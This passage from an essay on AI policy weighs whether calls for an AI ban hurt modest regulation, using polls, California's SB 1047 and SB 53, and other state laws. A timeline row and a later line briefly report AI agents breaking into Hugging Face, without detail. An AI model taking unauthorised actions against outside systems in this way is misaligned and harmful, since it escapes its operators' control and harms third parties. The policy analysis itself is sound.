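| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved them safe. Guardrails would require safety and security measures, including ones to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. "No regulation" would make users solely responsible for illegal activity.

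The same people answered all three questions. While 63% of respondents preferred a ban to no regulation, at most 21% can have preferred it to guardrails as well. At least two-thirds of the ban's supporters therefore did not choose it when the alternative was guardrails. In the same survey, support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

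The same voters were much more favourable to statements that did not mention a ban. Eighty-six percent agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The second statement describes a conditional prohibition, much like the ban that only 21% chose over guardrails. But people could agree with it without giving up anything, and neither question included an opposing argument. Support for government safety tests was 59% when the institute also presented the critics' case. The 86% result does not establish that those voters would want the off switch used if their own work depended on the model.

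Other polls found that people can support both strict and modest measures. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for an actual ban bill. Someone can back that bill in a poll and still prefer guardrails, as the June survey shows.

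Far fewer people support getting rid of AI altogether. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, a June 2026 survey of 1,000 people, offered a list of policies, and only 17.7% of respondents chose to ban the use of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Several of these pollsters have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the AI Policy Institute has a sister organisation that lobbies for AI safety policy, according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*. But news organisations without that stake found similar concern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in October 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

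The polls make it hard to argue that radical demands have destroyed public support for modest rules, but they can't show whether that support would have been higher if nobody had called for a ban. They also don't measure how strongly people feel, which matters because a legislator may care more about one well-funded opponent than about thousands of voters who mildly favor audits.

### The defeat of SB 1047

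The clearest case of opponents using radical warnings against a moderate bill is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down such a model completely, including all the copies they controlled, and a safety plan describing the conditions for doing so. In effect, the bill would have required every large developer to write its own conditional shutdown commitment.

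The bill's supporters included people known for warning about extinction. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Opponents dismissed the supporters as "doomers". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected more carefully that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

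Wiener made the bill more moderate as it advanced. He dropped a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors still opposed it. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August.

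Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill chose which models to cover by their size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he had to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones.

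Newsom may have drawn that distinction because warnings about extinction had made the bill seem speculative, because he wanted a respectable reason to side with an industry important to his state, or because he meant exactly what he wrote in his veto. None of these explanations requires the pause letter or Yudkowsky's article to have mattered. The bill was itself about catastrophic risk and would have raised the same objection if nobody had asked for a pause.

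### The state laws that passed

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report emphasised transparency, and Wiener used many of its ideas in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Unlike SB 1047, the new law does not require developers to be able to shut their models down or to say when they would do so.

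New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The table lists these decisions alongside the main demands and incidents.

| Date | Demand or incident | Decision on modest policy |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement | |
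| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | The *Statement on Superintelligence* | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | Sanders drafts a moratorium on data centres | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce their ban | |

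Three states passed laws while radical demands grew louder, which is some evidence that talk of a ban doesn't make every smaller rule unacceptable. The timing limits this evidence, though. SB 53 became law less than two weeks after the book was published and before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, so neither could have had much effect on it. All three laws also came before the Sanders-Casar bill, the most severe of the American proposals.

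Critics can reply that the laws passed because they were weaker. SB 53 left out the most demanding parts of SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The audits in Illinois fit that account less well, because California had left audits out of SB 53. The loss of a shutdown clause is not good evidence about the effect of campaigners' rhetoric either, since companies had strong commercial reasons to oppose the clause whatever campaigners said.

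### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The federal response shifted several times within ten weeks. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation.

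Trump was already against slowing down, which weakens the backlash argument that Sanders's ban helped to make regulation a partisan issue and so led to Trump's November speech. Ortutay and Sanders attribute his position to concern that China would gain an advantage, and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* lists him among the politicians and officials who had made that argument, along with Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump. Trump also became somewhat more open to guardrails after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The change might have come from the incidents, from AI executives asking for a slower pace, or from the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers.

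The response to Amodei's November plan is more informative. The plan stopped well short of a general pause, but Sacks still called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. He could have made this accusation even if nobody had ever proposed a ban. Moderate proposals from AI companies therefore face an objection that radical campaigners could not remove by keeping quiet.

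### Why the political history settles so little

Too much was changing at once for anyone to isolate the effect of radical demands. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In August technology investors and OpenAI's president helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules, and in December Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Each of these events could have made state legislators more or less willing to regulate AI. The Hugging Face attack then gave both radicals and moderates a new argument.

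The bills also differed in content, so they are not repeated trials of the same proposal, and four would be too few even if they were. Suppose that a modest state bill has a 70% chance of becoming law if radical demands do no harm, and 50% if they do. Counting SB 1047, three of the four bills became law. The probability of exactly three successes is 4 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> × 0.3, or 41%, if the demands are harmless, and 4 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 25%, if they are harmful. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should now think it 62% likely that the demands do no harm. That is a small change, and the calculation leaves out bills that legislators never introduced because they expected them to fail.

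The experiments, by contrast, isolate the effect of a radical group, but only on ordinary people, who don't vote on bills. In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Congress still hasn't passed a testing law, so public support isn't enough. A radical demand could leave public opinion unchanged and still give one governor or committee chair a reason to reject a modest bill, or frighten a company into accepting it.
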